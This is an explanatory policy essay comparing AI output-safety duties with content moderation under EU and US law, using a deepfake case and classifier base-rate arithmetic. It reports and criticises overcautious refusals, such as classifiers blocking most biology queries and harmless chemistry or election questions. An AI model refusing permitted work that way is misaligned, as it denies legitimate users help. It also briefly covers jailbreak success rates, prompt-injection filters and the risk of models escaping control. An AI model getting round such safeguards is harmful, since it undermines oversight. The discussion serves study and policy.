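# What output-safety requirements for AI services should cover, and where content moderation begins

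## What is an output-safety requirement, and what is content moderation?

Companies that offer artificial intelligence (AI) services, such as chatbots and image generators, limit what those services will produce, sometimes by choice and sometimes because they are required to. An *output-safety requirement* is a duty, set by a law, a contract or a technical standard, on those who build or run an AI system to prevent, limit or respond to harmful outputs. An output can be a written answer, a picture, a voice recording or computer code.

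In *content moderation*, companies that run social networks, video sites and web forums look for material posted by users that is illegal or breaks the service's terms. They then remove it, show it to fewer people or suspend the accounts responsible. European Union (EU) law on liability for such material goes back to 2000. Rules for AI outputs are much newer, and regulators, companies and scholars disagree about how much of the older law should carry over.

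### Duties about what a system produces

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added a clear example of an output-safety requirement to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems. Companies may not market a system whose purpose is to generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent. They also may not market an ordinary image generator from which such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards. This applies even if the maker never intended that use, and the maker must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release, companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

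The AI Act divides its duties between providers and deployers. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a *provider* as whoever develops or commissions an AI system and offers it under its own name. A *deployer* is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. If an insurer's staff use a software company's chatbot to answer customers' letters, the software company is the provider and the insurer is the deployer.

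A *control* is any measure that changes what a system outputs, who receives those outputs or what happens afterwards. The amendment's preamble lists many controls, including cleaning the training data, filtering results and detecting abuse. The most familiar is the *refusal*, in which the system declines to produce what the user asked for. Developers can train the model to refuse. They can also add a *classifier*, a separate model that scores each request or finished output for some type of harm and can block it or send it to a human reviewer.

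Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, call the added layer "active" moderation and the retraining of the model "passive" moderation. They found signs of an added layer in Microsoft's chatbot Copilot in 2024, when it responded to election questions with the stock reply "Looks like I can't respond to this topic" instead of generating an answer. Researchers often use "moderation" broadly, for any limit on an AI system, but EU law uses the word more narrowly.

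### Duties about what users supply

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, regulates online intermediaries, meaning companies that transmit or store information for other people. Article 3(t) defines content moderation as what these companies do to detect, identify and address "illegal content or information incompatible with their terms and conditions" that is "provided by recipients of the service". A recipient is anyone who uses the service to look for information or make it available. The definition's examples include demoting an item, stopping it from earning money, disabling access to it, removing it, and suspending or closing the account of the person who supplied it.

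A machine-written answer fits this definition badly. Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a medicine and the chatbot gets the dose wrong. The company's model wrote that answer, and no user provided it. The examples in Article 3(t) fit little better, because demotion and removal apply to an item already on the service, while a refusal prevents the item from being created.

The DSA's definition of a *hosting service* raises the same difficulty. Hosting means storing material "provided by, and at the request of, a recipient of the service". An ordinary upload meets both conditions, but a chatbot's answer meets only the second, because the user requests it and the model provides it.

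Microsoft reads the law this way in a footnote to its *Bing EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* for January to June 2026. It argues that Bing's search and generative features do not generally conduct content moderation in the DSA's sense, because users do not provide the outputs and Bing does not host them. Microsoft is arguing about its own obligations, and a narrow definition benefits it. The report also describes work that comes much closer to Article 3(t). Microsoft checks the pictures that users upload against records of known child abuse images, and it suspends people from image creation when they break its terms. An AI service can evidently do some content moderation in the strict sense even if most of its safety work falls outside the term.

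Çetin, Stanusch and Faddoul (2025), writing for the research group AI Forensics in *From “Googling” to “Asking ChatGPT”*, draw a different lesson from an earlier version of the same footnote. They see the misfit as a reason to widen the legal concept of moderation. They argue that a company shapes access to information when it decides what its chatbot will and will not tell people, and that it currently does so with far less outside scrutiny than a platform faces.

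### Five differences

The legal definition depends on who made the material. A platform restricts someone else's speech when it removes a post, but a company that changes its model's answers is altering its own product. Authorship is often mixed, though. For example, a user who writes a detailed prompt and uploads a picture contributes a good deal to the resulting image.

When a company acts on content usually depends on who created it. Çetin and colleagues contrast traditional content, which exists independently and which a company can take down, with generated content, which the company has to prevent or redirect as it is created. But Bing screens uploads before they enter its systems, and the EU's rule on intimate images requires providers to correct misuse after it happens.

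A chatbot's answer normally reaches one person, while a post can reach what the European Parliament and Council call "a potentially unlimited number of third parties". Much of the case for regulating platforms is based on how widely posts can spread. But an output can do harm even if only one person reads it. That person could follow instructions for making a poison, or could be in crisis and be hurt by a bad reply.

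Errors in content moderation and output safety also harm different people. When a platform wrongly removes a post, it restricts the author's speech and keeps readers from seeing the post. When it wrongly leaves a post up, it harms whoever the post defames or exposes. When an AI service wrongly refuses a request, it harms the person who asked, and usually nobody else learns of it.

But a filter applies to everyone at once, so a single mistake in it is repeated across many users. Çetin and colleagues report that in tests around the 2024 European elections, Copilot refused 90 per cent of election prompts in English and 28 per cent in German, so at least one of those rates was wrong. Three months later the English rate had fallen to about 30 per cent, with little public explanation.

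The last difference is in what a company can undo. It can restore a post it removed by mistake or reopen an account. Content moderation is therefore well suited to the *appeal*, a request that the company reconsider and possibly reverse a particular decision. When an AI service refuses a request by mistake, there is nothing to restore, though the user can reword the request or try another service, and the company can adjust the filter for the next person. The company can't take back a harmful answer once someone has read it, and in practice it can't take back a post that enough people have copied.

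### One photograph, seven stages

This hypothetical case involves both kinds of rule. A man in the EU uploads a photograph of a colleague to an AI image service and asks for a realistic version in which she is naked. The service produces it. He saves the picture and then posts it on a social network run by a different company, where other people reshare it. The colleague finds out and complains.

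| Stage | Who could act | Which kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| He uploads the photo | The image service, by scanning the upload | Content moderation |
| He asks for the altered image | The provider, through a trained refusal or a classifier that reads the request | Output safety |
| He receives it | The provider, through a classifier that checks the image before delivery | Output safety |
| He stores it | The image service, if the picture stays in his account there | Unsettled |
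| He posts it | The social network | Content moderation |
| Others reshare it | The social network, and any other service that copies reach | Content moderation |
| She complains | The network can remove the picture; the provider can repair its safeguards | Both |

Moderation can detect little when the photo is uploaded, because it is an ordinary picture, perhaps from an office party, and would not match any known abuse images. Only the request shows what the user plans to do with the photo, and by then the issue is what the system should produce.

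At that point the provider's duty under the amended AI Act applies. According to the Act's preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. They must also allow for foreseeable ways of getting around them, which would presumably include asking for transparent clothes instead of none. This ban probably doesn't cover the man, because it forbids use by deployers and someone acting for private, non-professional purposes is not a deployer, but criminal law may still apply to him.

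Storage is hard to classify because the same picture can be treated differently depending on where he keeps it. If he saves it to his phone, no service can act. If he leaves it in his account with the image service, the company stores it at his request, but the company's own model provided it, so only half of the hosting definition fits. If he downloads it and uploads it to an unrelated cloud drive, he provides it, and the drive's operator is a hosting service.

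Once he posts the picture, it matters much less that a machine made it. A user has supplied it to the network, and the DSA lists the unlawful, non-consensual sharing of private images as an example of illegal content. Under the DSA, a host is not liable for such material if it does not know about it and acts quickly once it does, and governments may not impose a general duty to monitor what users store. The image service, by contrast, has to anticipate the misuse before anybody complains.

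The colleague's complaint then has two parts, one for the network and one for the image service. The network has to decide what to do about the picture and tell her the outcome. Her notice should give the picture's exact location, so she may need to send further notices to other companies if copies appear on their services. The image service has to correct the misuse she reports, which in practice means fixing the safeguard so that the next such request fails. That doesn't remove the copies already in circulation. The amendment leaves national law in place for her own claims, such as those based on her rights to privacy and to her image.

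### The questions in dispute

People disagree about what output-safety requirements should cover, what role appeals should have, and where content moderation begins. A requirement could apply only to refusals and filters, or also to what happens after a response is delivered, including the suspension of users. It could cover only illegal material, or also false medical advice and replies that encourage self-harm.

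Appeals raise the question of who should have a right to an explanation, a review or a reversal. The man might want his account back. If a classifier has blocked a medical student's harmless request for an anatomy picture, the student might want the picture or just an explanation. The colleague, who may never have used either service, wants the image removed and some assurance that the system will not make another.

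EU lawmakers have already blurred the boundary between output safety and content moderation. Their list of safeguards for image generators includes "notice and action", the procedure from platform law by which anyone can report illegal material and the service must decide what to do. A single company may also run both the generator and the network, as with the chatbot Grok and the social network X, and it then owes both kinds of duty for the same picture. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA, a first for a chatbot. The DSA therefore applies to a service that writes its own answers, although its definition of moderation covers only what users supply.

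## Which controls should the requirement cover?

Companies can limit harmful outputs at many points, from choosing training data to suspending users long after release. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* that safety is a property of the whole system at least as much as of the model. A requirement that covered only refusals would leave out much of that system, but covering everything would mean applying the requirement to private conversations and user accounts.

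### Controls inside the model

The earliest control is *training-data filtering*. A language model learns from a huge collection of text, and the developer can remove documents on topics such as biological weapons before training starts. The model then lacks that knowledge, so it doesn't have to withhold it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering did not harm general performance and that its effects withstood attempts to undo them with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). But filtering has no effect on documents that the model receives later, for example from a web search. It also does little about harms that need no rare knowledge, such as a cruel letter, which takes only ordinary writing ability.

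In *safety training*, developers use examples to teach the model to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The model usually has only the conversation as evidence, so it can't check whether someone asking about overdoses is a nurse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports both kinds of error, harmful responses and refusals of harmless requests, from tests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. With no added instructions, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67 per cent of harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 5, refused 0.59 per cent of the harmless requests.

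These rates depend heavily on the test questions. When *BioFirewall* (2026) tested Claude models on biological sequences, Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37.6 per cent of the harmless ones and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused almost none of the harmless sequences, but it also failed to refuse the toxins.

Many requests mix harmless and dangerous elements, so developers also train models to give *partial answers*, which leave out the dangerous detail and help with the rest. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. A partial answer can still give away too much. Fable 5.1 did slightly worse on harmful requests than Claude Opus 5, mostly on questions about illegal drugs, where it tended to decline the explicit request and then add related practical detail. Many of these answers discouraged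 drug use, and a public-health worker might have considered some of them good advice, but Anthropic deliberately graded strictly and counted them as failures.

### Controls around the model

*System instructions* are text that the operator places before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. With the instructions from Anthropic's own Claude app, the share of Fable 5.1's responses that were harmless rose from 94.67 to 99.53 per cent, which removed about nine-tenths of its failures. Its refusals of harmless requests rose from zero to 0.34 per cent. Deployers, the businesses that build their own products on the model, write their own instructions, and Anthropic encourages them to add comparable safeguards. A duty on the provider alone would not cover the instructions in deployers' products.

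A company can change a classifier without retraining the model. For the first version of its classifiers, Anthropic wrote rules on what to allow and block, generated artificial examples from those rules, and trained one classifier to screen requests and another to screen answers. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design that reviews how AI companies screen traffic, these classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial *jailbreaks* (attempts to get round safeguards) from 86 to 4.4 per cent. They also raised the refusal rate in real use by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7 per cent.

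*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's replacement. A classifier that needs very little compute screens every exchange using the model's internal activity, and only suspicious exchanges get a second check, which needs more compute. In a trial, the system flagged 0.05 per cent of real traffic. OpenAI has used a similar sequence against biological misuse, with a fast classifier that identifies the topic and a slower model that determines whether the user may see the answer.

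An average error rate can hide large differences between users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) found that Anthropic's first version wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge test, but 26.05 per cent of those in an expert-level test. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes.

Sometimes a company knowingly accepts many wrongful blocks. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because the alternative was a delay of weeks or months. A less capable model answered the blocked queries. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier, which cut switches to the weaker model by about 85 per cent in its tests. Questions about lab results and symptoms now mostly reach Fable 5, but virology and toxicology questions still go to the weaker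 model.

A classifier can also miss all harmful material in a format it cannot process. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) tested two text-only filters on 300 items in image form, of which 100 were harmful, 100 were harmless but chosen to look suspicious, and 100 were ordinary. Both filters worked normally on text, but they blocked none of these items because they could not process images.

### Uploads, searches, ages and labels

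A service can detect copies of known child abuse images by computing a digital fingerprint of each upload and comparing it with a list of fingerprints from images already found. This method can't identify new images, including those the service's own model generates, so the service also needs a classifier to check the model's output.

When a chatbot searches the web, its operator can block a list of addresses, which keeps those pages out of the results and the answer. The block misses copies of the same pages at other addresses, and it doesn't affect what the model learned in training.

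Age checks range from asking for a date of birth to inspecting an identity document. Anthropic limits its Claude app to adults, while OpenAI applies stricter limits to users under 18. An age check determines which limits the other controls should apply, not whether a particular answer is harmful. A mistake either exposes a child to unsuitable answers or restricts an adult. The more reliable methods tend to collect more personal data.

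Crisis referral means recognising signs of distress and directing the person to human help. This is harder in long conversations. In simulated long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately from start to finish in 60 per cent of conversations without system instructions and 94 per cent with them, though the margins of error were wide. Referral details also need to be kept up to date. Anthropic names a current eating-disorder helpline in its instructions because an older, better-known one has closed.

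A label, either a visible notice or a hidden mark in the file, identifies content as machine-made. Labels can reduce deception, but they don't prevent other harms. If the man in the photograph example had received a clearly labelled fake, a naked picture of his colleague would still have been in circulation.

### Who can operate and test each control

Some developers release *open-weight* models, publishing the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) so that anyone can run or alter a copy. François and colleagues note that most models offered as online services come with some filters built in, while people who build on open models have to add their own. Ansari (2026) finds in *Beyond Training* that *fine-tuning*, or further training on new examples, removes controls inside the model, but controls run by an outside platform can persist. Training-data filtering seems to be the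 most durable control inside the model, given the resistance that *Deep Ignorance* measured.

| Control | Who can operate it | After someone downloads the weights | How an outsider could test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data filtering | Provider | Remains, though enough further training may erode it | Quiz the model on the missing knowledge |
| Safety training | Provider, or a deployer who fine-tunes | Fine-tuning can remove it | Send matched sets of harmful and harmless requests |
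| Partial answers | Same as safety training | Fine-tuning can remove them | Have experts grade whole answers |
| System instructions | Provider in its own app, deployer in its product | Whoever runs the copy decides | Compare the app with the bare model |
| Classifiers | Provider or deployer | Whoever runs the copy decides | Test each language and format, and repeat often |
| Upload matching | The service that receives the upload | Whoever runs the copy decides | Agree on a harmless test file, since the real images are illegal to hold |
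| Address blocking | Search service or deployer | Only a connected search service | Search for listed addresses |
| Age checks | Whoever runs the app | Nobody | Open test accounts, with the company's consent |
| Crisis referral | Provider or deployer | Whoever runs the copy decides | Simulate conversations and check the helplines |
| Labelling | Provider or deployer | Whoever runs the copy decides | Run a detector on sample outputs |
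| Monitoring | Whoever holds the records | Nobody, if the copy runs privately | Audit the company's records |
| Account enforcement | Whoever runs the accounts | Nobody | Audit a sample of decisions |

Outside tests of classifiers go out of date quickly. In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an individual tester, seconds0, measured how often Fable 5's classifier blocked harmless academic questions. The tester warns that Anthropic can retune the classifier at any time without changing the model, so the results describe a single moment. Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether a refusal came from the model or a filter.

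Companies can make the comparison easier by publishing results with and without their safeguards. Anthropic offers the model behind Fable 5.1 to vetted organisations as Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser limits. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) notes that the two differ by 5.1 points in Anthropic's own results on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks. Anthropic attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that fired on tasks with no cybersecurity content.

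### Why most flags are wrong when harm is rare

Even an accurate classifier flags mostly harmless conversations if harmful ones are rare enough. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day and 1 in 10,000 is harmful. Its classifier catches 95 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. The 0.1 per cent figure is realistic, because Cunningham and colleagues set some of their classifiers to flag that share of a public collection of chatbot conversations.

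| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,500 | 99,990 | 109,490 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 99,890,010 | 99,890,510 |
| Total | 10,000 | 99,990,000 | 100,000,000 |

The classifier misses 500 harmful conversations and wrongly flags about 100,000 harmless ones. Only 9,500 of its 109,490 flags (8.7 per cent) are right. In general, the share of flags that are right is *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of conversations that are harmful, *c* is the share of harmful conversations the classifier catches, and *f* is the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags.

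The share of flags that are right depends heavily on *p*, which companies rarely know. If 1 conversation in 1,000 were harmful, nearly half the flags would be right. If 1 in 100,000 were harmful, fewer than 1 flag in 100 would be right. To get half the flags right at the original *p*, the company would have to wrongly flag only about 0.0095 per cent of harmless conversations, less than a tenth of the starting figure.

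Whether this is acceptable depends on what follows a flag. If the service responds with a refusal or an answer from a weaker model, it blocks 95 per cent of the harm and slightly inconveniences the user in one harmless conversation in a thousand. That could be worthwhile for weapons but not for rude jokes. Human review is much more expensive. At one minute per flag, reviewing 109,490 flags a day would take about 1,825 hours, or roughly 228 people working eight-hour shifts. If every flag led to a suspension, the company would suspend more than ten harmless users for each harmful one.

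With any one classifier at a given moment, a company can always catch more harm by flagging more conversations, but it will also block more of them wrongly. A law that penalises only missed harm will therefore push companies towards wrongful refusals. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), who work for Enkrypt AI, a seller of safety filters, go further and argue that any reduction in missed harm must bring more wrongful blocks, lower quality or delay. That claim is too strong, because Cunningham and colleagues improved resistance to attack while lowering the flag rate.

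### Naming a control or naming a result

Lawmakers can require specific controls, such as running a classifier on every image before delivery. Or they can require a result, such as a limit on the share of tests in which the service produces prohibited images, and let the provider choose the method.

A requirement that names specific controls is easier to follow and to enforce. A small company knows what to install, and an inspector can check for it before anyone is hurt. A company that has complied also has some protection when a determined user gets past the controls, which matters because no current safeguard stops everything.

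But controls named in a rule go out of date. A year after Anthropic published its pair of classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues reported that a single classifier that read requests and answers together had less than half as many serious failures per attempt as the pair. A law passed during that year might have required the weaker design. A company could also install one of the text-only filters, meet the letter of the rule and leave its image generator unprotected.

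A named result avoids both problems, provided the test covers the service people actually use. China already uses numerical tests of this kind, but the number is hard to define. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examined a filter against malicious instructions aimed at AI systems that use outside tools. From a single test run, the rate of wrongful flags was either 11.70 or 1.51 per cent, and the share of attacks caught was either 94.77 or 0.80 per cent, depending on how the analysts counted the filter's decisions. Neither pair of figures showed that the filter sent 68.5 per cent of all traffic to a human reviewer.

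Anthropic's figures raise a similar problem. The company measured Fable 5.1's 0.34 per cent refusal rate without the extra classifiers it runs in its live service, so the figure leaves out harmless requests that those classifiers would have blocked. Switches to a weaker model are also hard to count, because the user still gets an answer, even if it is worse. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's safeguards disrupted outside testing and cut its score on one set of graduate-level science questions from 93.18 to 55.56 per cent. For a chemist, answers that much worse are closer to refusals than to normal answers.

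The EU's rule on intimate images combines the two approaches by setting a required result and suggesting controls in its preamble. That seems the better model for most harms, but to be workable, the required result must be more specific than reducing the likelihood of such images "sufficiently". The test for meeting it should cover the finished service with all its filters switched on. It should count both harmful outputs that get through and wrongful refusals, broken down by language and subject, and specify how to treat partial answers, switches to weaker models and referrals to human reviewers.

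Lawmakers still have good reason to name a few specific controls. Outsiders can't lawfully test for child abuse images in the usual way, so it is simpler to require matching against known images. Lawmakers may also value a working helpline number and a label in themselves, regardless of test scores.

### Private chats and user accounts

Monitoring and account enforcement act later than the other controls, and more on users than on outputs. OpenAI counts detecting misuse after the fact among its layers of protection, along with refusals and classifiers, and it handles accounts it considers higher-risk differently. The argument for including these measures in an output duty is that some misuse becomes visible only across many conversations. A company that doesn't review past use also can't learn where its safeguards failed.

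Who a user is already affects what they can get from a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes how organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for a less restricted version. A law that ignored accounts altogether would be hard to reconcile with such arrangements, which let a vaccine laboratory do work that the public version blocks.

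The main argument against reviewing past conversations is privacy, since a company has to keep conversations to review them. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Fable users must let Anthropic retain their data for 30 days. Ansari observes that monitoring individual queries directly affects users' privacy and that the law on it is less developed than the technology. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. A law requiring companies to search all these conversations for wrongdoing would resemble the general monitoring duty that the DSA forbids governments to impose on hosts.

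The base-rate problem is also worse for accounts than for single answers, because errors add up. If a system wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless conversations, someone who has ten harmless conversations a day, or 3,650 a year, can expect between three and four wrong flags a year. If the errors fell at random, a rule that suspended people after three flags would suspend about seven in ten such users within a year. In practice the errors would fall mostly on chemists, nurses and security researchers, and some of them would lose their accounts much sooner.

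An output duty can reasonably include automatic screening while the system produces an answer, because screening changes the output and needs no lasting record of who asked. It can also require companies to investigate reported failures and to keep enough data, for a limited time, to repair their safeguards. Lawmakers should write separate rules for having people read individual chats and for suspending users. Suspension is already content moderation under the DSA, and a suspended user loses much more than one answer. Lawmakers can let companies suspend users for serious misuse without making suspension part of the safety standard, and can require notice and a right of appeal.

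## Which harms should it cover?

Lawmakers who require controls must also decide which harms those controls should prevent. The outputs they might cover range from help with making a nerve agent to a tasteless joke. Some outputs are harmful in themselves, while others cause harm only if someone spreads them or acts on them. Providers can't recognise every kind of harm while the system is generating the output.

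### Six classes of harm

*Catastrophic harms* are deaths or damage on a very large scale, for example from a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid. Instructions for a weapon hurt nobody until someone follows them, but then nobody can undo the damage. A provider can usually recognise the topic of a request but not its purpose, since a vaccine researcher and a terrorist may ask the same question. It is also hard to judge how much an answer adds to what a library already offers. When an AI system acts on its own, its output causes harm directly, as when a model breaks into a hospital's computers.

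*Illegal content* is material that the law forbids people to make, hold or publish. Child sexual abuse material does harm as soon as it exists, and a classifier can often recognise it from the image alone. An intimate image of an adult is harder to classify, because the picture doesn't show whether she is a real person or whether she agreed. Fraud is harder still, because a good scam email looks like an ordinary message from a bank, and it does no harm until someone sends it. Laws on hate speech differ between countries and often depend on publication, but a provider asked for a sample propaganda leaflet can't tell whether the user will teach history with it or distribute it.

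*Harm to children and people in crisis* can happen as soon as one person reads the output. A strict calorie target is ordinary advice for most adults but dangerous for someone with anorexia. The provider has to know something about the reader as well as the text to recognise the danger. Signs that a reader is at risk may build up slowly over a long conversation, so a filter that checks one answer at a time will miss some of them.

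*False statements about real people* arise partly because models retain personal data from their training text. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) points to a growing number of cases of models generating defamatory falsehoods about individuals. If a chatbot wrongly tells an employer that an applicant has a criminal record, the applicant may lose the job. The provider will rarely notice, because true and false accusations look alike. A filter that blocked all accusations would also block accurate answers about convicted politicians. But once the applicant complains, the provider knows which claim to block.

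*Discrimination* is rarely visible in a single output. If a model ranks job applicants, one low score is not proof of bias, but the provider can find a pattern before release by submitting the same application many times under different names. An unfair ranking causes harm when an employer relies on it, while an insulting stereotype can hurt anyone who reads it.

*Lawful but offensive or misleading material* includes crude jokes, propaganda, conspiracy theories and bad advice. Much of it does little harm unless it spreads widely, but lawful advice that gives the wrong dose of a medicine can kill a single reader. To recognise this material, a provider has to judge truth or taste. That is manageable for doses, which a pharmacist can look up, but much harder for political claims.

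### The drafting of the EU's Code of Practice

The EU has already argued at length over which of these harms to include. Its AI Act requires companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose models, such as those behind the main chatbots, to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk broadly enough to include effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Much of the dispute was about the article's narrower requirement that the risk be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

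The European Commission appointed independent experts to write a Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Close to 1,000 participants from companies, universities and campaign groups took part. The list of risks changed across the Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and final *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). In the table, "mandatory" means that every company signing the Code must treat the risk as systemic, and "consider" means that it must look at the risk but may conclude it isn't systemic.

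| Risk | Second draft | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Large-scale cyberattacks | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Harmful manipulation | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Loss of human control over a model | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Discrimination | Mandatory if large-scale and illegal | For "potential consideration" | Consider |
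| Illegal or harmful content, including child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Consider | For "potential consideration" | Consider |

In choosing the second draft's mandatory risks, the drafters asked whether international frameworks already recognised a risk and whether a model's developer could assess it. They included discrimination but left out lawful expression and deliberate misuse. In the third draft, they took discrimination off the mandatory list and weakened the wording on illegal content. They called the omitted risks serious but said other laws dealt with them better. They named the AI Act's rules for finished AI systems, the DSA, the General Data Protection Regulation (the EU's privacy law) and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology platforms.

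The AI Act's own negotiators objected. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025) told the responsible commissioner that making the assessment of risks to rights and democracy voluntary "was never the intention". In their view, the drafters had confused which models the rules cover with which risks providers must assess. A model's capabilities help decide whether it is covered, but the provider of a covered model must assess every systemic risk it poses, including those that arise from ordinary abilities. Children's and human rights groups, including 5Rights Foundation and ARTICLE 19, supported them in *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process, and its director general, quoted by Eunews, said the Code had no concrete provision to protect access to reliable information.

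The wording of Article 3(65) supports the drafters, because it defines systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of models. The critics find more support in the Act's preamble, which includes illegal, false and discriminatory content among its examples of systemic risk. They also dispute the assumption that such harms are unrelated to advanced capabilities. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) cites research in which larger models understood African-American English better but were also more prejudiced against its speakers.

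The final Code gave the critics part of what they wanted. When companies identify risks, they must now draw on a long list of examples, including risks to public mental health, privacy risks, discrimination, and hateful or false content. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale. A company could therefore list child abuse images, note that much weaker models can produce them too, and do nothing more about them under the Code.

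Companies don't have that option for the four mandatory risks. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company must define measurable levels of capability for each one, including at least one level that its model has not reached. The company may release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, the campaign group WITNESS called the final version of the code more balanced than the drafts but said it still put companies' interests ahead of requests for stronger protection of rights.

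Even the mandatory item on manipulation misses many harms to individuals. It covers strategically distorting beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers. A chatbot that gradually encourages one lonely teenager to self-harm doesn't obviously fit, so the company would have to identify that danger separately, as a risk to public mental health.

### US laws limited to catastrophic risk

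California set a much higher bar. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk by its scale and its cause. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have done one of the following:

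- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

The summary in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the casualty threshold and these acts as alternatives, but the statute requires both.

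The definition leaves out many harms. If 60 people harmed themselves over a year after talking to the same chatbot, that would not count as a single incident. If a criminal asked a model for malicious code and then ran the attack himself, the item on cyberattacks would probably not cover it, because a human was directing the attack. The law also excludes information that people can find in a similar form from sources other than this kind of AI model.

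SB 53 doesn't prohibit any particular output. The largest developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state can penalise a company for breaking its plan, but the company writes most of it.

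New York moved towards the same model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) compares that version, which had a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, with California's law. The firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's complaint that the original Act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments in March 2026, and the amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as closely tracking California's law in many respects.

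Most state AI laws and proposals focus on matters such as bias and discrimination, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. Some states also have separate laws on companion chatbots.

Members of Congress have proposed both narrower and broader federal laws. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks, undergo independent audits and report incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell's October proposal addresses "catastrophic risks and other AI harms", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping,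 Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced an outline that three House members from both parties published in November.

Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. None of the proposals by Obernolte, Cantwell or Jacobs and their allies had become law by early December.

### The case for a narrow list

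Supporters of a narrow list value legal certainty. A company has to know before release what it must test and what would count as failure, and an engineer can't work out either from the phrase "risks to fundamental rights." Hochul made this kind of complaint about the RAISE Act.

Benifei and the other negotiators reply that the narrow reading also creates uncertainty. A company that follows a voluntary code can't be sure a court will read the Act the same way. Certainty also depends more on precise wording than on listing few harms. The EU's later ban on tools for making sexual images without consent covers an everyday harm in fairly exact terms. California's threshold of 50 casualties is exact after an incident, but nobody can calculate before release whether a model poses a "foreseeable and material" risk of reaching it.

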